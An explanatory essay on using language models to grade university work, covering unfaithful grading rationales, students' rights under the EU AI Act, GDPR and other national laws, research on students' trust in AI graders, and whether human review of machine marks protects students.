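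A chatbot asked in a new conversation to explain a mark has only the text that somebody pastes in. It can write a fluent new explanation, but it cannot recall how the mark came about. Its answer also has no effect on the next student's mark unless somebody adds it to the prompt. *SoK* (2026), a review of how people and models grade law exams, asks who is responsible for an individual grade and can correct it. A model can't take responsibility for a mark, although it can produce a different one on request.

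Researchers can test whether a model's stated reasons are the real reasons for its mark more easily than they can test a lecturer's. They can remove a paragraph and have the model grade the essay again, as often as necessary, with no memory of the first version, whereas a lecturer would remember the original. However, this does not help a student who receives a single rationale unless somebody runs the test.

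### When an unfaithful rationale is still useful

Feedback can be accurate and help the student improve without explaining the mark. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a high-school student simplifying a trigonometric function replaced 2 sin x cos x with 2 sin 2x instead of sin 2x. Gemini 3 Pro's comment correctly identified the error, which is what the student needed to know. But the model gave the answer 11 marks out of 14, while the expert marker gave it 2.

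The model may well have given the 11 for the reason stated in its comment, even though that reason doesn't justify the mark. The model wrote that the later steps had earned credit because they followed logically from the mistake, but under the expert's rubric the mistake invalidated those steps.

An explanation that misdescribes the work is useless as feedback, even if it shows why the model gave the mark. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, one comment criticised a student for naming quartz, a word that did not appear in the answer. A lecturer can catch this kind of error by reading the answer, but that won't show whether an accurate comment gives the actual reason for the mark.

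Faithfulness matters when someone uses the comment to predict or challenge a mark. The student with the 900-word essay can add evidence and will probably write a better essay next time, but the mark may not rise if it depended on length. The harm is greater when the real cause is a bias. If a model marks an essay down for non-native phrasing but comments that the argument is unclear, the student will work on the argument, and nobody reading the comment will have reason to suspect a style penalty.

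## What students are entitled to know and to contest

Suppose a final-year student at a public university in Dublin gets 58 for an essay, two marks short of an upper second. The feedback would fit almost any essay on the topic, and she suspects that a language model wrote it and chose the mark. Two European laws affect what she can demand. The AI Act regulates AI systems according to the harm they can do, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs how organisations use personal information. In December 2026 the GDPR is more useful to her, because the AI Act's rules for grading systems do not apply yet.

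### Why the AI Act treats grading as high-risk

An annex to the AI Act lists systems that evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk. According to the Act's preamble, such systems can determine the course of a person's education and career, and therefore their ability to earn a living. A badly designed system can also violate the right to education and perpetuate old patterns of discrimination. The Act imposes extra duties on companies that supply high-risk systems and organisations that use them, but it does not ban the systems.

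The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) distinguish marks that count towards a result from feedback that only helps students learn.

| Use of AI | High-risk under the draft guidelines? |
|---|---|
| Proposing grades for assignments that count towards a final result | Yes |
| Reporting on students' progress, if the teacher also uses the reports to decide grades | Yes |
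| Giving pronunciation feedback that plays no part in grades | No |
| Checking a teacher's exam questions for ambiguous wording | No |
| Calculating a weighted average of existing marks | No |
| Looking for anomalies in marking that a teacher has finished | No |

This classification depends on what the system is for, so a company can't avoid it by requiring a lecturer to approve each mark. The exemption for checking finished marking is narrow. It covers software that flags when a lecturer has marked one batch of scripts unusually harshly, but not software that proposes new marks. An LLM that acts as a second marker would therefore probably be high-risk.

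The European Commission's draft guidelines would also class a general-purpose chatbot as high-risk if its maker presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. If the maker excludes grading but a university uses the chatbot to grade anyway, the university may take on the maker's legal duties. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, the Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

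### Duties that start in December 2027

A company that supplies a high-risk grading system must manage the system's risks, examine its data for bias, document how it works and design it so that people can oversee it. A university that uses the system must follow the supplier's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. The university must also tell students that the system makes or helps to make decisions about them. Public universities must assess the effects on fundamental rights before first using the system.

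All these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027. It cites late technical standards and member states' slowness in setting up the authorities that will enforce the rules. By October 2026 only one of the standards had appeared, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline.

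A grading system already on the market in December 2027 comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Few LLM graders will keep the same underlying model until then. A new model could well count as a significant change, but the regulation does not specify whether it does.

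### Finding out whether a model was involved

The student in Dublin therefore can't yet use the AI Act to make her university tell her whether a model marked her essay. Some of the Act's transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026, but they don't cover a mark that a lecturer passes on. According to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*, they cover AI that interacts directly with people, synthetic content, emotion recognition, deepfakes, and text on matters of public interest.

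The rule on synthetic content may help students indirectly. Companies whose systems generate text must label the output in a form software can detect, and since 2 December 2026 this has also applied to systems already on the market before August. But the duty falls on the AI company, not the university, and the label may not survive when a lecturer edits the comment or pastes it into a feedback form.

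Her better option is to request the personal data that the university holds about her under the GDPR. The EU Court of Justice ruled in 2017, in a case brought by the Irish trainee accountant Peter Nowak, that a candidate's exam answers and the examiner's comments on them are the candidate's personal data. In a 2023 case about the Austrian postal service, the court ruled that people can normally demand the names of the specific organisations that received their data. If the student asks who received her essay and the answer includes an AI company, she has better evidence than any AI detector could give her. This answer would still not show whether the model chose her mark or only checked the lecturer's spelling.

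### The criteria and the reasons

Universities commonly publish their rubrics, but a student may also want to see the rest of the prompt. Neither law expressly entitles her to it, though the GDPR does give people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions.

In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled in case C-203/22 on what people are entitled to know about automated decisions. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because an automated credit check found that the customer might not be able to pay. The court ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the data. Explaining to what extent different data would have led to a different result could be enough, but handing over a complex formula would not, because most people could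 not understand it. A company that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

Applied to an essay, the ruling suggests that a university would have to disclose at least the substance of its instructions to the model. The university might also tell the student, for example, that the essay would have got 62 if the third section had cited its sources. To find this out, it would have to run the model on a changed version of the essay, because the model's own rationale may not reflect how it produced the grade. The court has not yet applied the ruling to grading.

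Article 86 of the AI Act creates a second right to an explanation. It applies to people significantly affected by a decision based on a high-risk system, if they believe the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for organisations that use AI, notes that the university, not the software company, would owe the explanation, and that the right also covers decisions in which a person took part. This makes it wider than the GDPR right, but it requires less detail about how the system reached its result.

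A student who relied on Article 86 in December 2026 would probably lose, although the article still formally applies from 2 August 2026, the date the guide gives. The omnibus postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the Act, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. But the postponed part contains the rule that makes a grading system high-risk, and the Act exempts existing systems until their design changes after the new date.

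### When a lecturer approves every mark

The GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. A mark that decides a degree class probably has such effects, but a quiz worth 2% of a module probably doesn't. The right has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. A university would struggle to show that machine marking is necessary when lecturers can mark the essays themselves. Consent is also doubtful if students have reason to fear that refusing will lead to a worse mark or a long delay. Even under the contract and consent exceptions, a student can give her own view, contest the decision and demand that a person intervene.

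Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, a decision still counts as solely automated if a person's approval of it is only a token gesture. Universities are likely to argue that no mark is solely automated because a lecturer approves each one, but the lecturer must have the authority and competence to change the mark and must consider the relevant data, which for an essay surely means reading it.

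A December 2023 ruling by the EU Court of Justice strengthens the student's case. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it only calculated scores and that the banks made the decisions. The court ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise people would lose their protection whenever one organisation calculated the result and another formally adopted it. A machine mark that lecturers nearly always accept resembles such a score. But SCHUFA and the banks were separate organisations, and the court has not decided whether the same reasoning applies when a lecturer uses a grading tool within one university.

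The time lecturers spend approving marks would be useful evidence of whether a person made a real decision, which is the legal test. At 250 words a minute, a 1,500-word essay takes six minutes to read, and a class of 50 takes five hours. If the grading platform's records show that a lecturer approved all 50 marks in 20 minutes, the lecturer spent an average of 24 seconds on each essay and cannot have read them properly. How often the lecturer changed a mark is weaker evidence, because a careful reader may agree with the machine's marks. A careful reader may also miss errors, but the legal test does not depend on whether the decision was correct.

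### The same student in Leeds, Ohio or Canberra

In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the rule on solely automated decisions. Organisations can now generally make such decisions if they tell the person affected, let them comment, and give them a way to contest the decision and have a human intervene. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin. A decision counts as solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement", so the rule would still cover a mark that received only token human approval. Students can request their markers' comments, but the law exempts their own exam answers from such requests.

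Ofqual, which regulates school and vocational qualifications in England, does not allow AI to be the sole marker of a student's work. It doesn't regulate degrees, so students have firmer protection against AI-only marking in their A-levels than in their university exams.

The US has no federal equivalent of the AI Act. Under the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), students can inspect their education records and ask for corrections. They can use this right to correct a mark that was recorded wrongly, but not to challenge one they think is too low. Much therefore depends on each university's rules. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that a student at Southern New Hampshire University had found her professor's conversation with ChatGPT in the comments on her essay. It included the rubric and a request for "really nice feedback". The professor said she had read the essay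 and used ChatGPT as a guide, which the university allowed. The university's guidance forbids staff to use such tools in place of authentic human feedback.

From 10 December 2026, Australia's federal Privacy Act will require the organisations it covers to state in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions they make with computer programs. This includes decisions that a person makes with substantial help from a program, so a lecturer's approval would not remove the duty. The Act covers the Australian National University, but most of the country's public universities come under state law instead. A privacy policy also describes only kinds of decisions, so a student could not learn from it how her own essay was marked.

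### Whether a machine's mark is academic judgement

If the student in Leeds appeals, she can challenge how the university reached her mark, but usually not whether the mark was right, which is a matter of academic judgement. This rule long predates language models. Once she has exhausted the university's procedures, she can complain to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator for Higher Education (OIA), the ombudsman for England and Wales, but the same limit applies there. According to the University of Oxford's *Office of the Independent Adjudicator*, the OIA reviews unfair procedures, maladministration and bias, but does not re-mark exams.

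The ombudsman has dealt with one complaint close to hers, described in the OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025). An MBA student complained that the feedback on their dissertation was too generic to be useful, and that an AI detector had identified part of the feedback as machine-written. The university denied using AI and explained that markers followed a template. The OIA rejected the complaint in July 2025. It gave more weight to the marker's account of how they marked the work than to the detector, since it considered that such tools can be unreliable. Two people had marked the dissertation, and an external examiner had confirmed the quality of the assessment. The OIA treated the complaint about the quality of the feedback as a challenge to academic judgement, which it can't consider.

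The OIA did not have to decide what happens when a model actually chooses the mark, and there is no known court ruling on a mark given by a language model. The usual definitions of academic judgement favour the student. Oxford describes it as a judgement where "only the opinion of an academic expert is accepted". The University of Cambridge's *Academic Judgment* refers to the professional and scholarly knowledge and expertise of university staff. A model is neither an academic expert nor a member of staff. If nobody read the essay, no academic judged it, so the student can complain about the procedure without arguing that she deserved a higher mark.

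The appeal rules protect the judgement of how well an essay meets the criteria, which somebody or something still has to make after the rubric is written. A university could argue that its academics exercised their judgement earlier, when they wrote the rubric, tested the model and decided to use it. Machine-marked multiple-choice tests are accepted on that basis, but their answer keys fix every mark in advance, and an essay rubric does not.

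If the lecturer read the essay and agreed with the model's 58, the mark is probably academic judgement even though the model suggested it. The student in Leeds would do better to ask who read her essay and what record exists of that reading than to argue that the feedback sounds artificial. A minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Education* confirms that English universities must have fair and transparent procedures that let students seek clarification of an assessment.

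US courts also defer to academics, but the limits of that deference could matter for machine marking. In *Regents of the University of Michigan v. Ewing* (1985), the Supreme Court refused to overturn a student's dismissal from a medical programme. It held that judges may override such a decision only if it departs so far from academic norms as to show that those responsible "did not actually exercise professional judgment". A student at a public university whose essay no human read could argue that nobody exercised such judgment, though a court might not consider one mark important enough to intervene.

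The ombudsman doesn't grade work, but a successful complaint can lead to a new mark. The OIA's *Themes in complaints* quotes a student whose case followed a marking boycott by university staff. After the OIA asked the university to re-mark the dissertation, its mark rose from 57 (a lower second) to 72 (a First). The case had no reported connection with AI. For a student who suspects a machine mark, the equivalent remedy is for a qualified person to re-mark the essay, preferably without seeing the model's mark.

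### Where the essay goes

A student may object to the university sending her essay to an outside company even if she is happy with her mark. The GDPR requires a university to have a contract limiting what a company may do with personal data it processes for the university. A lecturer who pastes essays into a personal chatbot account normally has no such contract, and some consumer services use conversations to train their models unless the user opts out. In the US, FERPA lets universities share student records with a contractor without consent, but only if the university keeps direct control over how the contractor uses them. Removing the student's name reduces the risk but may not make the essay anonymous.

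Privacy law can also make it harder to discover whether a grader is biased, because comparing marks by ethnic origin or disability requires sensitive data about students. The European Union's omnibus now lets universities use such data to detect and correct bias, but only where this is strictly necessary and anonymous or artificial data would not work. They must protect the data, keep it from outsiders and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The new rule does not oblige universities to run these checks, so a student who suspects that the grader marks her group down can't use it to demand one.

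## How AI grading affects students' trust

A student who trusts a grader relies on its marks without checking them. A grader is trustworthy if its marks are repeatable, accurate and free of group bias. Because trust is the student's attitude, it can change while the grader's trustworthiness stays the same, and vice versa. For example, a university can make students more confident in a grader that marks badly, and a rumour can make them lose confidence in one that marks well.

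Students can trust one part of the grading process and not another. If a lecturer secretly uses an accurate model, a student who finds out may still trust the model but no longer trust the lecturer. Another student may distrust the model but accept her mark because she knows the lecturer read her essay. Trust in the degree also depends on other students' marks. A grader that gives the whole class five extra marks may please every student but give employers a reason to doubt their degrees.

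### Why students accept bad marks

People accept an unwelcome decision more readily if they think the procedure was fair, an effect that psychologists study as procedural justice. A student who gets 52 on an essay has to decide whether the mark reflects weak work or poor marking. She will find it easier to blame her work if she knows that a qualified person read it, applied the same criteria to everybody and would look again if she pointed out a mistake. If she believes that nobody read it, she can dismiss the mark even when it is correct.

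OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, a report from the project that also tested three models on British psychology assignments, draws on focus groups of staff and students. Participants tolerated, and sometimes welcomed, differences between human assessors, but were less willing to accept such differences from AI. This is probably because two lecturers who disagree have both read the essay and can defend their views, whereas two different marks from the same software look like a malfunction.

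*Pull Requests From The Classroom* (2025) reports on focus groups that discussed a feedback tool called CARE. Students and educators saw some value in provisional suggestions from AI but wanted a person to make the final grading decision.

### A large survey and a real choice

The largest recent survey on students' trust in AI grading comes from Ulster University. In *From Novelty to Normalisation*, Gerard, Macleod and colleagues (2026) collected 1,314 student responses in February 2024, 2025 and 2026, along with responses from staff and doctoral researchers. They asked students whether they trusted AI to mark their work "instead of my instructor". Nearly half of all respondents strongly disagreed and most of the others disagreed. Around 10% agreed, and 2% of students strongly agreed.

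These answers did not change significantly over the three years, although students gained experience with ChatGPT and similar tools. Familiarity alone therefore doesn't seem to make students trust AI with their marks. Their confidence in teaching materials made with AI even fell slightly between 2024 and 2026.

The survey covered volunteers at one university, who received a £10 voucher. They responded to a statement about AI marking work instead of the lecturer, so even a student who would accept a model's mark after a lecturer had checked it should disagree.

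Students facing an actual choice have been more accepting. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), an instructor asked students for permission to have AI grade their handwritten university exams. Of 76 students, 60 (79%) agreed, and 16 refused or did not return the form. The instructor marked those 16 papers by hand, with the same marking scheme and on the same schedule.

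The instructor also examined every grade report before entering the marks, and students could have their exams regraded by hand. They were therefore agreeing to AI grading with human involvement, which the statement in the Ulster survey ruled out. Consent is also an imperfect sign of trust, because students may hesitate to refuse a request from the person who controls their grade, even when refusing carries no penalty.

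### High ratings for AI, higher trust in people

In *Humanizing AI Grading*, Riahi, Storozhevykh and Cateté (2026) surveyed 27 students in an undergraduate computer science course. Teaching assistants had already graded the students' final projects and given feedback. The researchers then had ChatGPT grade the same projects with the same rubric, and the assistants sent students this second evaluation with a survey. The paper doesn't name the underlying model.

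Students rated the AI grading an average of 4.2 out of 5 for fairness, 4.12 for clarity and transparency, 4.08 for consistency and 4.03 for trust. Yet 60% thought the teaching assistants' feedback was fairer, although the AI had given higher grades, and 55% trusted the assistants' feedback more. For clarity and transparency, 57% preferred the AI's feedback.

The ratings and the preferences are compatible, because a student who gives AI grading 4 out of 5 for fairness may think the assistants deserve 5. Riahi and colleagues report no such ratings for the assistants, so the size of the preference is unknown. The preference also may not hold among other students, since the 55% comes from a sample of 27 and has a margin of error of about 19 percentage points.

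The students knew which feedback came from AI and had seen the assistants' version first. Some may have distrusted the AI feedback because of its label, but others had a specific complaint. One student reported that the AI had given a project 29 points out of 68 and marked as missing features that the group had built. To separate these reactions, researchers would have to hide the source of each version and vary which one students saw first.

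### An experiment with information about the grader

Orgill, Rice and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised experiment to test whether explaining an AI grader makes students trust it more (*The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders*). They recruited 155 students from an introductory programming course at a large US public university. For a little extra credit, the students described in plain English what short pieces of code did, and GPT-4 graded their descriptions and suggested improvements.

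The 74 students in the control group learned only that an AI was grading them. The 81 in the treatment group also read that the researchers had checked the grader against real students' answers, that it was about as accurate as human graders, and that it graded overall meaning instead of looking for keywords. They were told that the grader was occasionally wrong and advised to try rewording a rejected answer. They then took a short quiz to check that they had understood. For each graded question, they saw the grader's past accuracy and the number of answers that figure was based on.

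Afterwards, both groups rated a series of statements from −2 (disagree) to 2 (agree).

| Statement | Average with the information | Average without it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI graded me accurately | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| The AI's feedback helped me improve | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| I like this grader | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| I want it to help me prepare for exams | 1.07 | 0.95 |
| I want it to grade my exams | 0.78 | 0.84 |
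| I would rather wait a week for human feedback | −0.02 | −0.05 |

Only the difference in perceived accuracy was statistically significant. That result is not very secure, because the researchers compared the groups on nine statements. If the tests were independent and the information had no effect on any of the nine, there would still be about a one in five chance of at least one difference this strong. The students in the treatment group had also just passed a quiz on the claim that the grader was about as accurate as a person, so some of them may have been repeating that claim.

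The information made no detectable difference to whether students wanted the AI to grade their exams. The groups were large enough to rule out a large increase, but willingness could still have risen by up to about 0.3 points. Both groups were already fairly willing to have the AI grade them. Orgill and colleagues suggest this may be because the course already used a different automatic grader, and students could appeal to staff if it made a mistake.

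The two groups also left similar open comments. Among those who commented, 26% of the 53 students in the treatment group and 30% of the 44 in the control group complained that the grader was too strict. Some students accepted AI for practice but wanted a person to verify marks that counted.

Both groups knew that an AI was grading them, so the experiment can't show what happens when a lecturer admits to using one. It tested the effect of favourable information about the grader in a short exercise with almost nothing at stake.

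Accuracy figures can also give false reassurance. The researchers aimed to test the grader on at least 20 answers per question and to keep its accuracy above 80%. If a grader gets 16 of 20 answers right, its accuracy on new answers could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 92%, so a student who sees only "80%" would trust the figure too much.

### A survey before and after disclosure

Abualkishik, Turaev and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating ChatGPT for Grading Programming Assignments*, tested whether telling students that AI had graded their work changed their views of the grading, though without a control group. They surveyed 158 programming students at three institutions during the 2024/25 academic year. The students received their grades and feedback, answered seven questions about the grading, and then learned that ChatGPT had done it. When they answered again, the averages rose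 for all seven questions, including those on trust and fairness.

The researchers report a p-value of 0.015, but their other figures imply that they ran the test on the seven question averages, not on the 158 students. If all seven averages rise, this test always gives a p-value of 2/128, or about 0.016, even if each rises by only a hundredth of a point. The test also treats the seven questions as independent, although the same students answered them all and a slightly better mood could have raised every average.

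Students also rated "the grading process" in the first survey but "ChatGPT's grading process" in the second, so they were not answering quite the same question. A control group that answered twice without learning about ChatGPT would have shown how much the averages rise anyway. Abualkishik and colleagues consider the rise too small to matter in practice.

Students said they trusted ChatGPT because it was objective and consistent, but they had not seen how it performed in the researchers' test. In that test, GPT-4o marked 188 C++ assignments three times each, and its average mark rose from 65.6 in the first run to 70.4 in the third. Over the three runs, its marks averaged 5.3 below the faculty's, and its marks for individual assignments were mostly between 18 below and 8 above the faculty's. Learning that ChatGPT had graded them gave students none of this information, so a rise in trust would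 not show that they could judge their marks any better.

### The "social contract" between staff and students

A more accurate grader may not satisfy students who want a person to read their work. Razzaq and colleagues put this concern in the title of their 2025 qualitative study, *Introducing GenAI to assessment in higher education risks the social contract between staff and students*. The report from their project, OpRaise, describes nine focus groups with 14 staff and 11 students from the three universities in the psychology study. In the report, "social contract" means the unwritten expectation that students make an effort to learn and that academics take their work seriously, treat them fairly and support them.

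Some students said they would feel "cheated" if AI marked their work. A student at Manchester Metropolitan University said that someone who had worked hard and got terrible feedback from AI might feel that the work "hasn't been received by anyone of importance". A Cambridge student said that talking to a lecturer about an essay almost inspired them to try harder. Another student asked who would learn anything if both students and teachers used AI.

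Participants struggled to tell human feedback from AI feedback of the same length. Students can therefore value having a human reader even when they can't detect one in the comments. Better wording from a model would not replace knowing that a lecturer had thought about their argument, and students can't rely on the style of the feedback to find out whether one had.

The focus groups can show why students object, but 11 students are too few to show how common the objection is. In the University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*, one of the researchers says that "many" students would feel cheated, whereas the report says "some". The participants mostly discussed how they would feel, not how they had behaved after receiving a machine's mark. Students in a class of 400, whose essays go to a marker they never meet, might feel they have less to lose from AI grading.

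Trust was low before anyone introduced AI. Students doubted that universities offered value for money, and staff suspected that universities would use AI to cut jobs. The participants' reactions to AI marking seem to have amplified these suspicions, so the same AI grader could damage trust more at a university that is already making staff redundant.

### When students find out for themselves

A student at Southern New Hampshire University found a ChatGPT conversation showing that her professor had used it to help with feedback without disclosing it. The conversation did not prove that a model had chosen her mark. The discovery could still damage trust in the professor, since the student had reason to believe that the comments were the professor's own.

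Bennett (2026), in *AI, University Legitimacy, and the New Social Contract*, describes a professor at Northeastern University who secretly made course materials with AI while forbidding students to use it. Students could object to that double standard even if the materials were excellent. Although the case did not involve grading, the same objection would apply to a lecturer who bans AI in essays and then grades them with it.

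Lecturers who don't disclose their use of AI can also harm colleagues who don't use it. Students can't take a lecturer's silence as a sign that a person wrote the comments, so they may suspect AI behind any generic feedback, as the MBA student who complained to the ombudsman did.

Lecturers may not disclose that they use AI because they expect students to respect them less for it. In *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026), one teacher expected students to think that a teacher who disclosed AI use did not work hard, and another expected them to see AI-assisted checking as a shortcut. These are teachers' predictions, not students' actual reactions, and some of the teachers work in schools. Jisc's *New findings highlight the benefits of a collaborative approach to AI* reports that participants in its UK marking pilots also found it difficult to decide how to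 tell staff and students about AI use.

Telling students that AI graded their work can lower their trust in the lecturer, but they may trust the lecturer even less if they find out for themselves. Suppose a class's trust is 80 out of 100 if students believe a person marked their work, 60 if the lecturer tells them about the AI, and 20 if they discover it themselves. If the chance of discovery is p, secrecy gives an average trust of 80 − 60p, which is worse than disclosure once p exceeds a third. In a class of 50 where each student independently has a 1% chance of noticing, there is about a 39% chance that at least one will notice, and that student can tell the rest.

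The trust scores are invented, and no study has measured all three. To test whether disclosing AI grading raises trust, researchers would need to randomly assign classes to be told about it or not, and then record what students do, such as how often they appeal, visit the lecturer or use the feedback to revise their work. Until then, there is little evidence for the general claim that disclosure raises trust. The case for telling students doesn't depend on that claim. If a student trusts her mark because she wrongly believes that a lecturer chose it, the truth may give her a good reason to ask for a second look.

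### Whether more trust is better

Too little trust can make students learn less. Orgill and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Hsu and colleagues in which students wrongly believed that an automatic grader only looked for keywords, and often answered badly as a result. They also cite Zhao and colleagues' 2025 study of a grader for mathematical proofs. Students who used it wrote proofs that scored 11% better, but only about half said they were satisfied with it and that it had helped them improve. Such students might benefit from trusting the grader more.

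Too much trust can also harm students. In a 2023 experiment, also cited by Orgill and colleagues, Li and colleagues deliberately made a grader give wrong verdicts. Marking wrong answers as correct harmed students' learning, because they were less likely to suspect a mistake when told they were right. Marking correct answers as wrong harmed only some students, probably those less engaged with the exercise.

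The overall level of trust in an AI grader is a poor target, as the example of appeals shows. Suppose the grader gives 20 of 100 students marks that are too low. If students trust the grader so much that only 5% appeal, whether or not their marks are right, the university will correct one mark and check four others needlessly. If they trust the grader so little that half appeal, the university will correct ten marks and check 40 others needlessly. But if students can recognise doubtful marks, so that 70% of those with wrong marks appeal and 10% of the others do, the university will correct 14 marks and check eight others needlessly.

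Students need to know about the grader's errors to make that distinction, and repeated grading can mislead them. The models that Corsi and colleagues tested consistently undervalued strong work, so a student with an undervalued First who asked for another run would probably get almost the same mark and might wrongly conclude that it was right. Knowing that the grader tends to mark strong essays down would help her more.

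A university could raise students' trust in an AI grader just by changing its name. Some participants in the OpRaise focus groups agreed that students might have more confidence in "a specialised marking tool", described as highly reliable and developed for psychology essays, than in "AI marking". The project used general-purpose models, which often disagreed with lecturers about the degree class. Renaming them would make students less likely to question the marks without making the marks more accurate.

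## Whether human review solves these problems

The usual remedy for unstable, biased or unexplained machine marks is human review, in which a person checks each mark and can change it before the student sees it. Habibullah and colleagues call human oversight of consequential grades a requirement. But the economist Rigissa Megalokonomou says in Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026) that whether oversight works "tends to get assumed instead of being tested". Review protects students only if the reviewer forms an independent view of the work, can recognise a wrong mark, has time to look for one and is willing to change it.

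### How a suggested mark pulls the reviewer

Suppose a lecturer marking an essay alone would correctly give it 74, but a model gives it 62. With 62 on the screen, she settles on 68. She has read the essay and corrected half the error, but the student still misses a First. Psychologists call the influence of the model's mark on hers anchoring.

Errors can survive review even when they are easy to see. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek school teachers to review a deliberately wrong mark of 5 out of 10. The teachers saw a list showing which of the five parts of the pupil's answer were correct. Some reviewed work with four correct parts, which deserved 8, and others reviewed work with one, which deserved 2. The researchers told some teachers, chosen at random, that a colleague had given the 5, and told the rest that an AI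 grader had.

| Mark the work deserved | Source of the suggested 5 | Average error left after review |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Colleague | 1.4 |
| 8 | AI | 1.6 |
| 2 | Colleague | 1.9 |
| 2 | AI | 1.8 |

A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have been wrong by three points. Review therefore removed about half of the error when the mark was too low, and less than half when it was too high. After adjusting for differences between teachers, the researchers estimate that the AI label made the remaining error 22% larger when the mark was too low (the raw averages differ by 14%). The label made no significant difference when the mark was too high.

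No group graded the work without a suggested mark, so the experiment can't show how much of the remaining error came from anchoring. Some teachers may instead have thought that one correct part out of five deserved more than 2. A registered trial, *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading*, includes a group that grades without a suggested mark, but its registry entry gives no results.

The AI label has a small effect, about three marks out of 100. But the effect appeared when marks were harsh, and LLM graders often mark strong work too low, as they did on the British psychology assignments. Lecturers also have no list of correct parts, so they would find such errors harder to spot than the Greek teachers did.

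The reason for the effect is unclear. Goulas et al. attribute most of it to teachers' belief that the AI was competent, but the teachers rated the AI's ability below the human colleague's, even when the mark was harsh.

In other fields, reviewers have given AI too little weight. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that professional radiologists did no better on average when they saw an AI's predictions. They underused the predictions and treated them as independent of their own information. The researchers conclude that, unless radiologists stop making these mistakes, it is usually best to leave a case entirely to a person or entirely to the AI. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) describes an online fact-checking experiment in which people also responded too little to the AI, but made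 less effort when it was confident. A lecturer could distrust AI in general and still miss a wrong mark because a confident suggestion made her read less carefully.

Warnings may help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that people who knew the AI could be wrong adopted less of its bias in a classification task. In one experiment, 93% of those warned said afterwards that they had noticed errors, compared with 82% of the others.

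In a small trial at KU Leuven in Belgium, seven teaching assistants tried a prototype in which GPT-4o scored essays on each criterion and a person had to accept or edit every score. Keulemans, Meller and colleagues report in *The X-AIssessment Assistant* that three of the assistants welcomed the model's scoring of referencing style and language. "You can almost blindly accept it," one said. The three kept this preference even after learning that the model agreed with people less well on language than on content. Requiring a tick for each criterion records a decision but doesn't ensure that anyone has read the essay.

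### Whether reviewers have time

A lecturer has to read an essay to check its mark properly, so AI can't remove that part of the work. Any time saved has to come from writing the feedback. For a class of 50, writing 200 words to each student takes more than eight hours at 20 words a minute, whereas reading the same amount of AI-drafted feedback takes 40 minutes. Careful review could still save hours if the drafts need little editing.

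Explanations of the marks give reviewers more to read. Four of the seven assistants at KU Leuven worried about the workload, and one expected to save no time because "you need to read a lot more".

*AI-augmented judgement in teacher performance assessment* (Ersozlu, Ledger and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI support reduced marking time and workload at the University of Newcastle in Australia, where assessors normally spend three to four hours on each trainee teacher's portfolio. But only six assessors took part, and they marked different portfolios with and without AI, so the ones they marked with AI may just have been easier.

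### Mathematics tests with every mark checked

*Human-in-the-Loop LLM Grading for Handwritten Mathematics Assessments* (Vanhoyweghen, Holst et al., 2026) describes six short tests in two undergraduate courses at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel. In each test, students had ten minutes to solve two problems by hand. Software scanned the sheets, cut out the answers and removed anything that identified the student. GPT-5.1 then marked each answer five times, using a worked solution and a detailed points scheme. The software proposed the highest of the five marks, to avoid marking students too low, and a person accepted or changed it. The stakes were low because the six tests together could add at most one point to an exam mark out of 20.

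The researchers timed six graders on sets of 30 answers, with and without the machine's marks. Having them reduced grading time by 23.3% (95% confidence interval 1.1% to 40.5%). Graders needed about half a minute per answer, so they saved roughly seven seconds on each.

Even that figure is uncertain. The paper's introduction gives 16%, and the labels on the raw timings don't fit the published calculation. One reading of those labels gives a saving of only about 7%. The timings also exclude the work of writing and repeatedly revising the points schemes and of checking the scanned student numbers. The researchers don't report what the GPT-5.1 runs cost.

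GPT-5.1 mostly agreed with the graders. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) between GPT-5.1's median mark and a grader who could see its marks ranged from 0.50 to 0.91 across the questions. QWK between two people marking without it ranged from 0.70 to 0.96. The 0.50 came from a question where both people had applied a step missing from the points scheme. In about 3% of comparisons, GPT-5.1 and a person differed by more than any two people did. These are probably the worst machine errors, but no independent panel established the correct marks.

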